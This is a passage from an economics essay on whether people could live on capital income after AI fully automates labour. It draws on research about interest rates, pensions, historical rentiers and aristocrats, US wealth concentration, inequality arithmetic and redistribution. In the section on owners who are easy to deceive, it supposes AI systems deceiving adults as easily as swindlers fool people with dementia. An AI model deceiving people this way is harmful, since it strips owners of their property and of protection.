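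Financial markets give little sign that investors expect such returns. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, since both reduce the reason to save. In the online post behind that paper, they noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that such AI was probably far off or that markets were badly underestimating it. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent once automation is complete, which is plausible on their assumptions.

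### Three households

Consider three households that receive no wages and live on returns alone:

| Capital owned | Yearly income at 5 percent | Yearly income at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If ordinary living costs $20,000 a year, a household needs $400,000 at a return of 5 percent but only $100,000 at 20 percent. The third household, with $200,000, could therefore pay half its bills at the lower return and twice its bills at the higher one. This assumes its wealth is in claims on productive firms. If the $200,000 is the home it lives in, the household saves rent but has no cash income, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain much less from automation than shares in firms.

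The second household can't live on its capital at either return. If someone else paid its bills and it reinvested all its returns, its $10,000 would take about 13 years to grow to the $100,000 it needs at 20 percent. At 5 percent it would need $400,000, which would take about 76 years.

No return helps the first household, and about a quarter of Americans are in its position or have more debts than assets.

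### What the income buys

These results hold only if living costs stay at $20,000. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) offers a framework for thinking about how those costs might change. It treats humans and machines as two kinds of economic entity. Both supply work, and both use up output, such as food for humans and electricity for machines, to maintain themselves and multiply. Production also needs something that neither can make more of, such as land or energy.

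When machines are not very productive, they compete with people, and supporting more machines leaves less for people. More productive machines can produce enough to leave people better off. The danger in Korinek's framework is a "Malthusian" race for whatever remains scarce. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes what he and Joseph Stiglitz think this could lead to, with superintelligent machines, or humans who have enhanced themselves, commanding more and more of the scarce resources and most other people falling below subsistence.

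This pressure would arise even if machines owned nothing, because a data center owned by human shareholders competes for the same land and electricity. But a household that owned farmland would gain as bidding raised land prices, so the people most at risk are those who have to buy or rent everything they use.

The usual reply is that cheaper production would more than compensate. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income, though the share is much higher with urban land included. Suppose $1,000 of the $20,000 living cost pays for land, energy and raw materials, and the rest pays for the labor and machines that turn them into meals and heated rooms. If automation cuts that $19,000 by 90 percent, living costs fall to $2,900. At a 20 percent return, even the household with $10,000 could then cover about two thirds of its bills. Resource prices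 would have to rise eighteenfold to push living costs back to $20,000.

Rapid growth could do that fairly quickly. If the economy grows by 16 percent a year, the supply of resources stays fixed, and their owners keep receiving 5 percent of income, resource prices also rise by 16 percent a year, reaching eighteen times their starting level in just under 20 years. The household that spends its whole $40,000 every year falls behind after about 25 years. If it spends only $8,000 at first and reinvests the rest, its income grows as fast as resource prices, so it never falls behind.

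Cheaper production protects owners for a while, but afterward they need to keep reinvesting. The supply of resources would grow, since machines could build power plants, find ores and grow more food on each acre. Trammell and Patel think the resource share may stay low for a long time but would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Resource prices would then rise faster than the economy as a whole. Scarcity would also reduce the return on machines, so people who owned machines but no land would face higher prices and lower income.

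### Saving without wages

Most people now acquire capital by saving part of their pay. Someone who saves $3,000 a year for 40 years at a return of 5 percent ends up with about $360,000. Without wages, she would have nothing to invest, however high the return.

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) shows how this can harm an economy long before automation is complete. People in the model live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, save half their pay and invest it in machines and in their own skills. The old live on the income from both and spend all of it. Machines can replace the young but not skilled older workers.

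In their example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive. The wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53, while the old, who own the machines, gain. The young now save only half as much as the previous generation did, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills and earns even lower wages. Total output settles above its original level, but the generation that was young at the time of the breakthrough and every later generation are worse off.

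Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small advances do lasting harm, while large ones eventually help.

The 2012 result also depends on the old leaving nothing to their children. *Automation and Welfare* (Ghazanchyan, Goumilevski and Mourmouras, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reproduces a version of that result and then adds bequests. If parents care enough about their children, they pass the gains down and automation can benefit every generation. About half of households plan to leave an estate, but many families have too little to pass on.

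Inheritance would matter much more than it does now. At a 20 percent return, $1,000 invested at birth and left alone would be worth about $95,000 at age 25. Trammell and Patel expect a child's eventual wealth to depend on how much the parents have per child and what fraction they pass on, since no one could earn back a family fortune that an earlier generation had spent. If people live much longer and keep their capital until they die, their children could spend most of their lives with neither wages nor an inheritance.

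## Pensioners and rentiers as precedents

Hundreds of millions of people, most of them old, already live without wages. Hanson compares humans to retirees in the hope that everyone could remain a customer for decades after they stop working, as pensioners can. But most pensioners do not live mainly on capital. Some wealthy families have lived on property for centuries, though many heirs lost most of their fortunes between 1914 and 1950.

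### Three kinds of claim

In a pay-as-you-go pension, the government collects contributions from today's workers and pays them to today's pensioners, with little or no capital set aside. In a funded pension, a worker's contributions buy shares, bonds and buildings, and she later lives on the returns and the money from selling these assets. A private rentier owns such assets directly, usually because she saved for or inherited them.

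All three draw on what the economy produces in the year the retired person spends the money, because nobody can store thirty years' worth of bread and nursing. Suppose a village of 100 workers and 25 retired people bakes 1,000 loaves a week, and the retired eat 200 of them. The village could tax the workers 200 loaves, or the retired could own the ovens and receive 200 loaves as rent. The workers keep 800 either way. Funding pensions in advance makes a difference if the savings paid for extra ovens, because the village then bakes more.

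The arrangements differ in who has to agree to pay. A pay-as-you-go pension depends on a legislature that keeps collecting contributions and on workers who accept paying them, partly because they expect a pension later. A pensioner with a funded pension needs firms that pay dividends, a fund that passes the money on, and buyers when she sells assets. A private rentier needs the same firms and buyers, but no fund. The funded pensioner and the rentier also need a government that does not tax their income away or let inflation destroy its value.

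Full automation would undermine pay-as-you-go pensions first, because their money comes from wages. The contribution rate they require is

(average pension / average wage) × (pensioners / workers)

The mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000. According to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025), they had 33 in 2025 and will have 52 by 2050. If everyone in the younger group worked and everyone in the older group drew a pension of half the average wage, the share of wages needed to fund those pensions would rise from 11 percent in 2000 to 16.5 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in 2050. If nobody earned a wage, a tax on wages would raise nothing. A government could tax capital instead, but pensioners would then depend on a new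 political decision. A funded pension would keep paying as long as the firms it invested in did.

### What pensioners live on

Public transfers, mainly state pensions, provide 56 percent of the income of people over 65 across the OECD, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. Work provides 27 percent, private occupational pensions 7 percent, and capital about 10 percent. The capital figure includes voluntary private pensions, so funded pensions and private wealth together supply only about a sixth of the total. The figures cover whole households, so some of the income from work belongs to younger relatives.

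Countries differ a great deal in where older people's income comes from. Public transfers make up around 80 percent of it in France and Austria. In the Netherlands, occupational pensions alone provide 39 percent, and in Canada capital provides over 40 percent. For the United Kingdom, Abdi (2026) reports in *Pensioners’ weekly income rises by 3.6pc* that state benefits, including the state pension, supplied 47 percent of pensioners' gross income in the financial year ending in 2025, and occupational pensions supplied 27 percent.

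Averages also obscure how few people have much capital income. The Congressional Research Service's *Income for the Population Ages 65 and Older* (2025) uses survey and administrative data for 2019. Social Security, the US state pension, provided 29.5 percent of older Americans' total income, earnings 27.3 percent, and pensions and retirement savings 23.8 percent. For the poorest fifth, Social Security provided 83 percent of income, while interest, dividends, rent and business income together provided 1 percent. More than half of older Americans lived in households with some income from interest, dividends, rent or business, but the median amount was $1,332 a year.

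Pensioners are therefore good evidence that people can live fairly well without working. Across the OECD, the over-65s have 87 percent of the average person's disposable income. They are much weaker evidence that people can live off capital, since most of their income comes from transfers that a legislature can change. The Congressional Research Service notes that US Social Security's reserves are on course to run out in 2034. The program's continuing income would then cover 81 percent of scheduled benefits unless Congress acted.

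### How Parisian rentiers lost their fortunes

Private rentiers did live on capital, and historians know a lot about those in Paris because the city's tax archives recorded what people left when they died. In *Inherited vs self-made wealth* (2014), Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal define rentiers as people who died with less than their inheritance would have been worth if they had let it grow. Between 1872 and 1927, rentiers made up about 10 percent of Parisians and owned 70 percent of the wealth. The same economists found in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* that the very rich were typically in their seventies and eighties before the First World War.

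Their way of life could have gone on indefinitely. Suppose a rentier has wealth W, earns a return r, and wants her heirs' wealth to keep pace with wages, which grow at rate g. She needs to save gW each year and can spend the rest:

(r − g)W

In *The End of the Rentiers*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2017) consider someone who inherited 530,000 francs in 1852, enough to put her in the middle of the richest 1 percent. For her heir to hold the same rank thirty years later, the fortune had to grow by about 2 percent a year, to 959,000 francs. Rising asset prices accounted for nearly half of that growth. She could supply the rest by saving 22 percent of her income from capital, and still spend each year what an average worker would earn in about 37 years.

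By the late 1940s, someone at the same rank had a capital income of less than two years of an average worker's pay, even before tax. Between 1912 and 1947, the average estate grew 6.5-fold in francs, while labor income grew at least 90-fold. Taxes took less than 5 percent of rich Parisians' capital income around 1900 and about half of it by the 1940s. Piketty and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in capital incomes to taxation.

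The other half is harder to blame on any one policy. In their simulations, a family that kept spending 34 years' worth of pay each year would have gone bankrupt by the early 1950s even without taxes. Cutting that to about 14 years' worth from 1912 on would have saved it, but only someone who foresaw both world wars and the Great Depression would have known to cut back that far. Rentiers still made up about a tenth of Parisians after the Second World War, but they were much poorer.

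Part of their loss came from rising wages, which made servants, a large expense for rich Parisians, more expensive. Full automation would reverse that change. Servants fell from nearly 10 percent of the city's adults before the First World War to 3.5 percent by 1962. But the estates of the richest 0.1 percent also lost value relative to consumer prices, and by around 1950 they were worth about a fifth of their peak. War, inflation and taxation could reduce owners' purchasing power in the same way no matter how cheap labor became.

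### Inflation and default

Inflation can transfer wealth from one person to another without any change to the buildings and machines. Germany's inflation of 1921 to 1923 is the best-known example. A dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. Before the war, a 10,000-mark bond was worth about $2,400, enough to support a careful saver for years. By the end of the inflation, a loaf of bread cost roughly 200 billion marks, so repayment of the whole bond would have bought almost nothing.

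For most of this time the courts held that a mark was a mark, so borrowers could legally repay old debts, including bonds, at face value in nearly worthless money. A 1925 law restored most mortgages to 25 percent of their original value, but ordinary holders of government bonds got only 2.5 percent, with better terms for those who had bought before mid-1920.

Farmers with mortgages and firms with old loans gained what their lenders lost. Shareholders did better than bondholders because the factories they partly owned could still sell goods at the new prices, though many had to sell their shares cheaply to buy food. People planning to live on capital are therefore affected by whether their assets pay a fixed sum or a share of what a business earns. Automation would tend to push prices down, but it would not stop a government from printing money to cover its deficits, which is what caused Germany's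 inflation.

Pay-as-you-go pensioners can lose a large part of their income even without inflation. During the debt crisis that began in 2010, Greece cut pensions repeatedly to meet the conditions of its foreign lenders. By 2013 it had abolished holiday bonuses once worth two extra monthly payments a year, and a 2012 law had cut pensions above €1,000 a month by 5 to 20 percent. A retiree who once received €1,200 fourteen times a year had an annual pension of €16,800. With 5 percent off each payment and no bonuses, she received €13,680, nearly a fifth less. Greece's highest administrative court ruled the 2012 cuts unconstitutional in 2015, after they had been in effect for more than two years.

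The same crisis also hit funded claims. In 2012, Greece exchanged its privately held bonds for new ones and wrote off 53.5 percent of the old bonds' face value. Greek pension funds were among the holders. A fund that invests mainly in its own government's debt gives its members little protection from that government's financial troubles, even though they own assets on paper.

### Owners who are easy to deceive

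The argument for ownership also assumes that people can keep their property when others are much more capable than they are. Elderly people with failing memories are already in this position. A woman with dementia may own a house and a large share portfolio but rely on a son, a carer or a bank clerk to explain every document she signs.

Most such people keep most of what they own, but theft is common. Surveys from many countries suggest that about one in fifteen people over 60 is financially abused in a given year, often by someone they know. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over reported to the FBI's internet crime center that they had lost nearly $5 billion. That is a tiny fraction of what older Americans own, though many victims never report their losses.

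In many of these cases the victim transfers the money herself or signs a power of attorney, so the transaction looks valid to the bank. She depends on other people to recognize the deception, such as a suspicious daughter, a judge who appoints a guardian, or a bank employee who delays a transfer. These protectors are about as capable as the thieves. If AI systems could deceive healthy adults as easily as a swindler deceives someone with dementia, relatives and judges would be no harder to fool than the owner. People would then need AI systems they could trust to protect them.

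### The comparison with the landed aristocracy

Some critics of the ownership argument compare humanity to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before industrialization, land was the main form of capital, and a small class owned most of it, lived on the rents and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed large investments, which landowners seemed well placed to make, but within two centuries they had become a minor part of the new economy. On this account, growth came mainly in new firms that landowners neither owned nor understood. Humans could likewise start out owning all capital and then fail to own most of what AI systems build.

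French estates fit this account fairly well, though the change came late. In an earlier version of their study of French wealth, Piketty and colleagues found that aristocrats' share of the largest estates rose until 1857, then declined as industrial and financial fortunes grew. Overall wealth inequality kept increasing until the First World War, so aristocrats were being displaced by other rich people rather than by the public.

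Britain fits less well. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used official valuations of the wealth left by 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but peers' wealth rose faster than inflation and roughly kept up with GDP per person. Their decline began only after the First World War. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts their average wealth at death at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

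Bond and Morton infer that many peers had moved money out of farming before farmland prices fell. Other landowners profited from industry while keeping their land. In Britain, coal generally belonged to whoever owned the ground above it, so a landowner could collect a royalty on every ton without running a mine. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff that later exported Welsh coal. Railway companies had to pay landowners for the land they built on. The Grosvenor family, now headed by the Duke of Westminster, turned fields outside London into Mayfair and Belgravia and still owns much of both.

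These families owned things that industrialists needed and could not make more of. People who own land, minerals or water might profit as much from data centers and robot factories. But such owners are only as secure as the laws that protect their property. Parliament nationalized coal royalties in 1938, with about £66 million in compensation.

The British evidence starts about a century after industrialization began, so it cannot show how landowners fared in the early decades. Bond and Morton leave out land held in family settlements, which included many of the great estates, and have no data on money in trusts. Some new peers were rich industrialists, who raised the average for peers. A peer could also keep the same multiple of average income while the peerage's share of national wealth shrank, because the population grew faster than the peerage. This dilution would matter a great deal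 if the number of AI systems with property grew quickly.

When peers did lose wealth, they lost it along with other rich people. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1920 and peaked at 80 percent after the Second World War. The richest 1 percent of Britons' share of the country's wealth fell from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent in the early 1980s, and peers' wealth fell roughly in line. The aristocracy had already lost much of its power to prevent this. In 1911, after the House of Lords had rejected a budget that taxed land, Parliament removed the Lords' veto over taxes and spending.

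The comparison gives good reason to doubt that human owners will go on steering production, but it is little help in predicting whether they will be poor. The median peer remained a millionaire in today's money throughout the period. Clark and Cummins followed other English families through rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that their wealth also lasted, with a correlation still present five generations apart. They estimate that each generation keeps 70 to 75 percent of the underlying advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family that began with ten times the average wealth would expect to have about 1.5 to 1.7 times the average after five generations.

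Aristocrats could also adapt in ways that humans might not be able to, by putting their sons into banking or marrying them to the daughters of manufacturers. Many successful manufacturers wanted country houses and titles, which gave them a reason to preserve the old owners' property. An AI system would not need to marry into a human family to gain respectability, and a human cannot join the more productive group by changing profession.

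### Why workers support pensioners

Pensioners have protections that do not depend on owning anything. They vote, often at higher rates than the young. They have working children who would have to support them if the state stopped. They once paid contributions themselves, so many workers think they have earned their pensions. Most workers also expect to be old one day, which gives them a reason to keep the system going. These protections help explain why legislatures usually find it hard to cut pensions, but they do not guarantee payment. Greece cut pensions when it had to borrow the money from foreign lenders.

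Full automation would weaken most of these protections. People could still vote, but whether a state would keep paying people it does not need is a separate question. Nobody would have working relatives to turn to. Later generations could not claim, as the first could, that they had earned their support by working. AI systems that ran firms or collected taxes would have no reason to protect pensions for their own old age, as human workers do.

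Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are more hopeful about the precedent. They note that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, including old, disabled and destitute people. Rich citizens pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund a legal system that would punish them if they didn't, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this arrangement from continuing. They also take seriously the opposing argument that democracy and the welfare state grew because industry needed healthy, educated workers who could organize and strike.

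People with severe disabilities from birth are a closer precedent than pensioners in one respect, because many never work or pay contributions. Rich countries support them anyway, so past work cannot be the only reason societies pay. But they too have relatives who work and vote, and any taxpayer could become disabled or have a disabled child.

Such support could take a much smaller share of output in an automated economy. If output were ten times what it is now and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of it. Whoever controlled the rest would give up relatively little, but if AI systems were in control, they would not be supporting their own parents or their own old age, as today's workers do when they fund pensions.

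## Ownership concentrated in few human hands

People in general can live on returns from capital only if most people own capital. Human ownership alone doesn't guarantee this, because humans would still own the capital if a single family owned every factory on Earth. In the United States, half of all households own almost none of the shares.

### Who owns capital now

The US Federal Reserve estimates each quarter how much household net worth (assets minus debts) different groups hold. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that the richest 1 percent held a larger share in the second quarter of 2026 than at any time since the series began in 1989.

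| US households, by wealth | Share of all household wealth | Share of company shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 36% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 12% |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | about 1% |

The last column combines several Federal Reserve figures. Beren gives the 51 percent, and McGeever, in *ROI-Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*, gives the richest tenth's share as just over 87 percent. The poorer half's 1.1 percent, for the first quarter, comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The other two entries are calculated by subtraction. The figures cover both privately held and listed corporations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

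Among the poorer half of American households, average wealth is about $63,000, and among the richest 0.1 percent it is more than $200 million, according to *Már nem elég tehetősnek lenni Amerikában* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The article also reports that since 2019 the wealth of the richest 0.1 percent has more than doubled, and the poorer half's wealth has grown by an even larger percentage. Rising house prices and pandemic aid explain most of the poorer half's gain.

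The gain in wealth did not reach the poorest families. Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too* reports that the median family had $215,900 in wealth in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's latest survey of family finances. Among the poorest quarter of families, the median was $1,700, down from $3,800 three years earlier.

According to Trammell and Patel, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In the survey, the median family in the poorest quarter has $1,700, which implies that at most about one family in eight has no wealth or negative wealth. The survey counts cars as wealth, which may explain part of the difference. The difference hardly matters for someone who has to live on returns, because $1,700 earns $340 a year even at 20 percent.

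Global figures are rougher. The World Inequality Lab, a research group in Paris, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of all wealth and the poorer half about 2 percent. Világgazdaság reports that 556,850 people, about one in 15,000, have at least $30 million each and together own $63.8 trillion.

### The weight of housing

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually a home with a mortgage. A mortgage magnifies the effect of price changes on the owner's wealth. A family with a $250,000 house and a $200,000 mortgage has $50,000 in equity, and a 20 percent fall in the price wipes that out. According to Beren, the poorer half's share of US wealth peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and fell below 1 percent after the housing crash.

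Automation could leave these homeowners behind even without a crash. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house is not used to make computers, robots or energy, and that the very rich will not want it either. The land beneath it is a small part of its value. The price of the median US house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners have mostly paid for an aging building and for being near other people, and city land may lose some of its premium when nobody commutes to a job there.

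### How unequal incomes could become

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For incomes, it is half the average difference between two randomly chosen people's incomes, divided by the average income. If a fraction p of people shared all income equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 1 − p.

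Trammell and Patel start from a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, incomes would be as unequal as wealth, so the income coefficient would rise to 0.75.

The starting figure for wealth is probably too low. The shares in the table, together with the 15 percent held by the richest 0.1 percent, also give a coefficient of 0.75 if every household within a group is assumed to be equally rich. Wealth varies within each group, so the true value must be higher. Trammell and Patel originally used an estimate of 0.83 from UBS, which may have been closer, but dropped it because they suspected an error.

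People own different mixes of assets, however. By the same method, Trammell and Patel find a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for listed shares, and 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022. Startups, which could gain most from automation, have even fewer owners. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality would settle at "say, 0.95", which is as unequal as an economy where one person in twenty receives everything. The highest figure recorded for any country is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014.

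The 0.95 figure is an illustration, not the output of a model. It assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate, earns the same return, saves the same fraction and suffers no sudden losses. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn more, in which case inequality would not stabilize.

### The saving gap

Suppose two groups own capital worth A and B and earn the same return r. Each year the first spends a fraction a of its wealth and the second spends a fraction b. If returns and spending flow continuously, after t years they own

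A × e^((r − a)t) and B × e^((r − b)t)

Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their wealth:

(A / B) × e^((b − a)t)

The ratio of the two groups' wealth depends on the difference in their spending rates, not on the return. If the groups start equal and spend 3 and 8 percent of their wealth a year, the ratio after 50 years is e^2.5, or about 12 to 1. The return still determines whether the group that spends more becomes rich or poor. The table shows what each group owns after 50 years for every dollar it started with.

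| Return | Spends 3% a year | Spends 8% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.70 | $0.22 | 12 to 1 |
| 20% | $4,900 | $400 | 12 to 1 |

With a 5 percent annual return, the second group loses more than three quarters of its wealth over 50 years. With a 20 percent return, it becomes 400 times richer but ends up proportionally just as far behind the thrifty group. Spending is less unequal than wealth. The thrifty group spends less than the second group for almost 20 years, and after 50 years it spends about 4.6 times as much.

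People with little capital may have no choice about what fraction they spend. If two households each need $20,000 a year and earn a 20 percent return, the one that starts with $90,000 has to sell assets to cover its needs and runs out of money in about eleven and a half years. The other, which starts with $110,000, has $200,000 by then. A billionaire who spends $10 million a year uses only 1 percent of his wealth. Piketty thought the pressure to cover basic needs explained why the rich save more. Trammell and Patel doubt that it is the main reason, because the very rich also save more than the merely rich.

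Wages used to limit how far people's wealth diverged. Someone who earns a 5 percent return on her wealth and spends 8 percent of it each year loses 3 percent of it. If she also saves $3,000 a year from her pay, her wealth moves toward $100,000, where the saving replaces the loss. Without pay, it moves toward zero. Saving by the rich also used to raise wages and lower returns on capital, but it would no longer do so once machines had replaced labor.

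### Heirs and unequal returns

Dividing inheritances counteracts the saving gap. Splitting a rich person's fortune among four children every 30 years slows the growth of wealth per heir by about 4.6 percentage points a year, if the heirs marry people without money. That would almost cancel a spending gap of 5 points, as long as the other group's wealth was not split in the same way.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children, which would divide a fortune among heirs much faster. He doubts this would matter much, because other rich people would not split theirs. He also thinks division reduces fortunes more effectively when returns are low. But high returns raise everyone else's wealth too, so they don't change how much an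 extra heir reduces the family's relative position.

Trusts and longer lives could also keep fortunes together. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that pay heirs an income without letting them spend the capital, which would prevent them from squandering it as heirs often have. If medicine greatly extended lives, owners might keep accumulating wealth for centuries before anyone inherited it.

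The rich may also earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he argued that this was because they could afford better managers and had more investments to choose from. If the thrifty group in the example also earned 2 percentage points more, the ratio after 50 years would be about 33 to 1. AI advisers might narrow this difference by giving small savers good advice cheaply, but that would not necessarily give these savers access to young private companies, which are often closed to small investors.

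People who saved equally would still end up with unequal wealth because of luck and differences in how much risk they took. Suppose an investment gains 60 percent in a good year and loses 40 percent in a bad one, with even odds. Investors who put in everything gain 10 percent a year on average, but after one good year and one bad year they have only 96 percent of what they started with (1.6 × 0.6). Investors who keep half their money in cash have 104 percent (1.3 × 0.8). Over many years, most of those who invest everything lose nearly all of it, and a lucky few become immensely rich. Trammell and Patel show that, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to people who take close to the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth.

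### What a few owners would buy

Spending in the United States is already unequal. McGeever cites an estimate by the economist Mark Zandi that the fifth of Americans with the highest incomes do nearly 60 percent of consumer spending, though other economists' estimates are lower. If all households lived on returns from the wealth they hold today, earned the same rate of return and spent the same share of it, the poorer half would do 2.3 percent of the spending.

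Firms would then have a strong reason to study the tastes of a small group. A thousand families can eat only so much, so they would spend most of their money on other things. Trammell and Patel imagine "quadrillionaires" competing for the world's most beautiful beach. Others might pay for space travel, private museums or research into aging. Unusual tastes average out across millions of customers, but if a thousand families did all the spending, one family's new interest in astronomy could double the world's output of telescopes.

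If a thousand families owned most capital, medical research might neglect rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 80,000 sufferers worldwide, but if each family had five members, probably none of the owners would have it or need a drug for it. Research on the owners' own illnesses might be well funded, and other people would benefit if the resulting drugs were cheap to copy. Software and films made for the owners could benefit others in the same way, but coastal land could not, because more for an owner means less for someone else.

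### Living on gifts

People without property could still work for one another, or for owners who prefer a human performer or nurse. If that did not bring in enough to live on, somebody would have to give them money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack thezvi, accepts that once labor is worthless, people without capital receive charity or die. He counts government payments as charity if the recipients have no leverage over those who pay. But voters who can remove the government have some leverage, so "charity" describes private gifts better than tax-funded payments in a working democracy.

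A customer spending donated money is worth as much to a shop as any other customer. Recipients of cash would also have some influence over what the economy makes, since they would decide how to spend it. If donors gave food parcels and apartments instead, the donors would make most of those choices.

Thezvi expects the bill to be small compared with total wealth, but that depends heavily on returns. Suppose the richest 0.1 percent of American households, who own about $28 trillion, agreed to give $20,000 a year to each of the roughly 68 million households in the poorer half. This would cost nearly $1.4 trillion a year, which is almost everything the donors' capital would earn at a 5 percent return. At a 20 percent return, it would take about a quarter of what their capital earns, and if their wealth then grew by 16 percent a year, that share would fall below 6 percent after a decade.

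So rich owners in a fast-growing economy could afford to support everyone, but it is less certain that they would. Total charitable donations in the US were about $590 billion in 2024, according to the annual Giving USA estimate. That is less than half the cost in the example, and much of it went to churches, universities and hospitals. Thezvi thinks people are becoming less willing to pay for a generous welfare state. He hopes abundance would reverse this, but only up to a point.

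Foundations could make giving more dependable because they don't need a donor to decide to give every year. US law requires them to spend about 5 percent of their assets annually. If they earned 20 percent and spent only the minimum, their assets would grow by 15 percent a year. Trammell and Patel therefore expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of all wealth. Waiting lets a foundation give far more later, but it doesn't help people who need to buy food now.

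The problem is harder across borders. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones partly by combining imported equipment with underused labor, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop under full automation. Incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. People in countries with little capital would depend on foreigners, whose governments they cannot vote out. If the 556,850 people with at least $30 million gave away their entire annual return on that wealth, it would come to about $1,560 a year for each person alive at a 20 percent return, or about $390 at 5 percent.

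### Does it matter what others own?

Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality among humans even if everyone is comfortable. Thezvi reports that Patel finds it hard to justify a future in which Larry Page's heirs own galaxies, even if ordinary people receive the equivalent of $10 million a year. Thezvi does not object to such a future. He cares most about how much each person can consume, and he cites a review of many studies that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being. Such studies cover today's range of inequality, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a Gini coefficient of 0.95.

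Alexander's post, a reply to an earlier essay on the blog No Set Gauge, offers several reasons why the gap might matter less than it seems. The essay argued that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth because everyone would earn the same return. As the saving-gap formula shows, equal returns freeze it only if people also spend the same fraction of their wealth. Alexander imagines that capital grows a thousandfold in a year and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of one payment has $25 million a year later. A billionaire has become a trillionaire and is still 40,000 times richer, but the saver can buy almost anything she wants.

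Relative wealth decides who gets goods that nobody can make more of, however rich everyone has become. Someone less wealthy could not outbid a trillionaire for a particular house in Paris, for example. Alexander thinks this would mostly affect prestige goods, such as old artworks and land on Earth, and he does not consider that a very harmful kind of inequality. But owners with vast projects could also bid up the price of land needed for food and housing.

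Thezvi thinks a stronger objection is that enough wealth becomes political power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham's worry that the rich will sway elections, buy pardons or take over news media. Someone with an income of $10 million a year then has reason to care that someone else owns a galaxy, because the galaxy's owner might be able to change the laws that secure that income. Thezvi's acceptance of extreme inequality depends on a stable political order, which the inequality itself could undermine.

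Thezvi and Alexander also doubt that current property rules would last long enough for the most extreme outcomes to occur. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax large fortunes once they no longer needed capitalists to produce growth. Thezvi expects a surviving democracy to redistribute heavily. If democracy did not survive, he expects whoever took control to decide who owned what. They disagree with Trammell and Patel less than it appears, since Trammell and Patel describe what would happen without strong redistribution in order to argue for redistribution.

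New rules could be good or bad for people who hope to live on their shares. A democratic government can tax a trillionaire without touching a retiree's savings, but a ruler who does not need the retiree's vote could take the wealth of both.

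## Spreading ownership through public funds and grants

A government can respond to concentrated ownership by taxing the owners and paying everyone cash, or by making everyone an owner. Governments tried the second approach long before anyone proposed it for AI. Alaska and Norway have invested oil money for their residents for decades, Russia gave its citizens claims on state firms in 1992, and a 1971 US law made about 80,000 Alaska Natives shareholders.

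### Cash, public funds or personal shares

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. Private philanthropy gives them none. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives them a little, because they can still vote for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a state, adds the rights of a shareholder, so the state can collect a firm's dividends even if the firm moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own income-producing assets, which pay them dividends directly rather than through the government.

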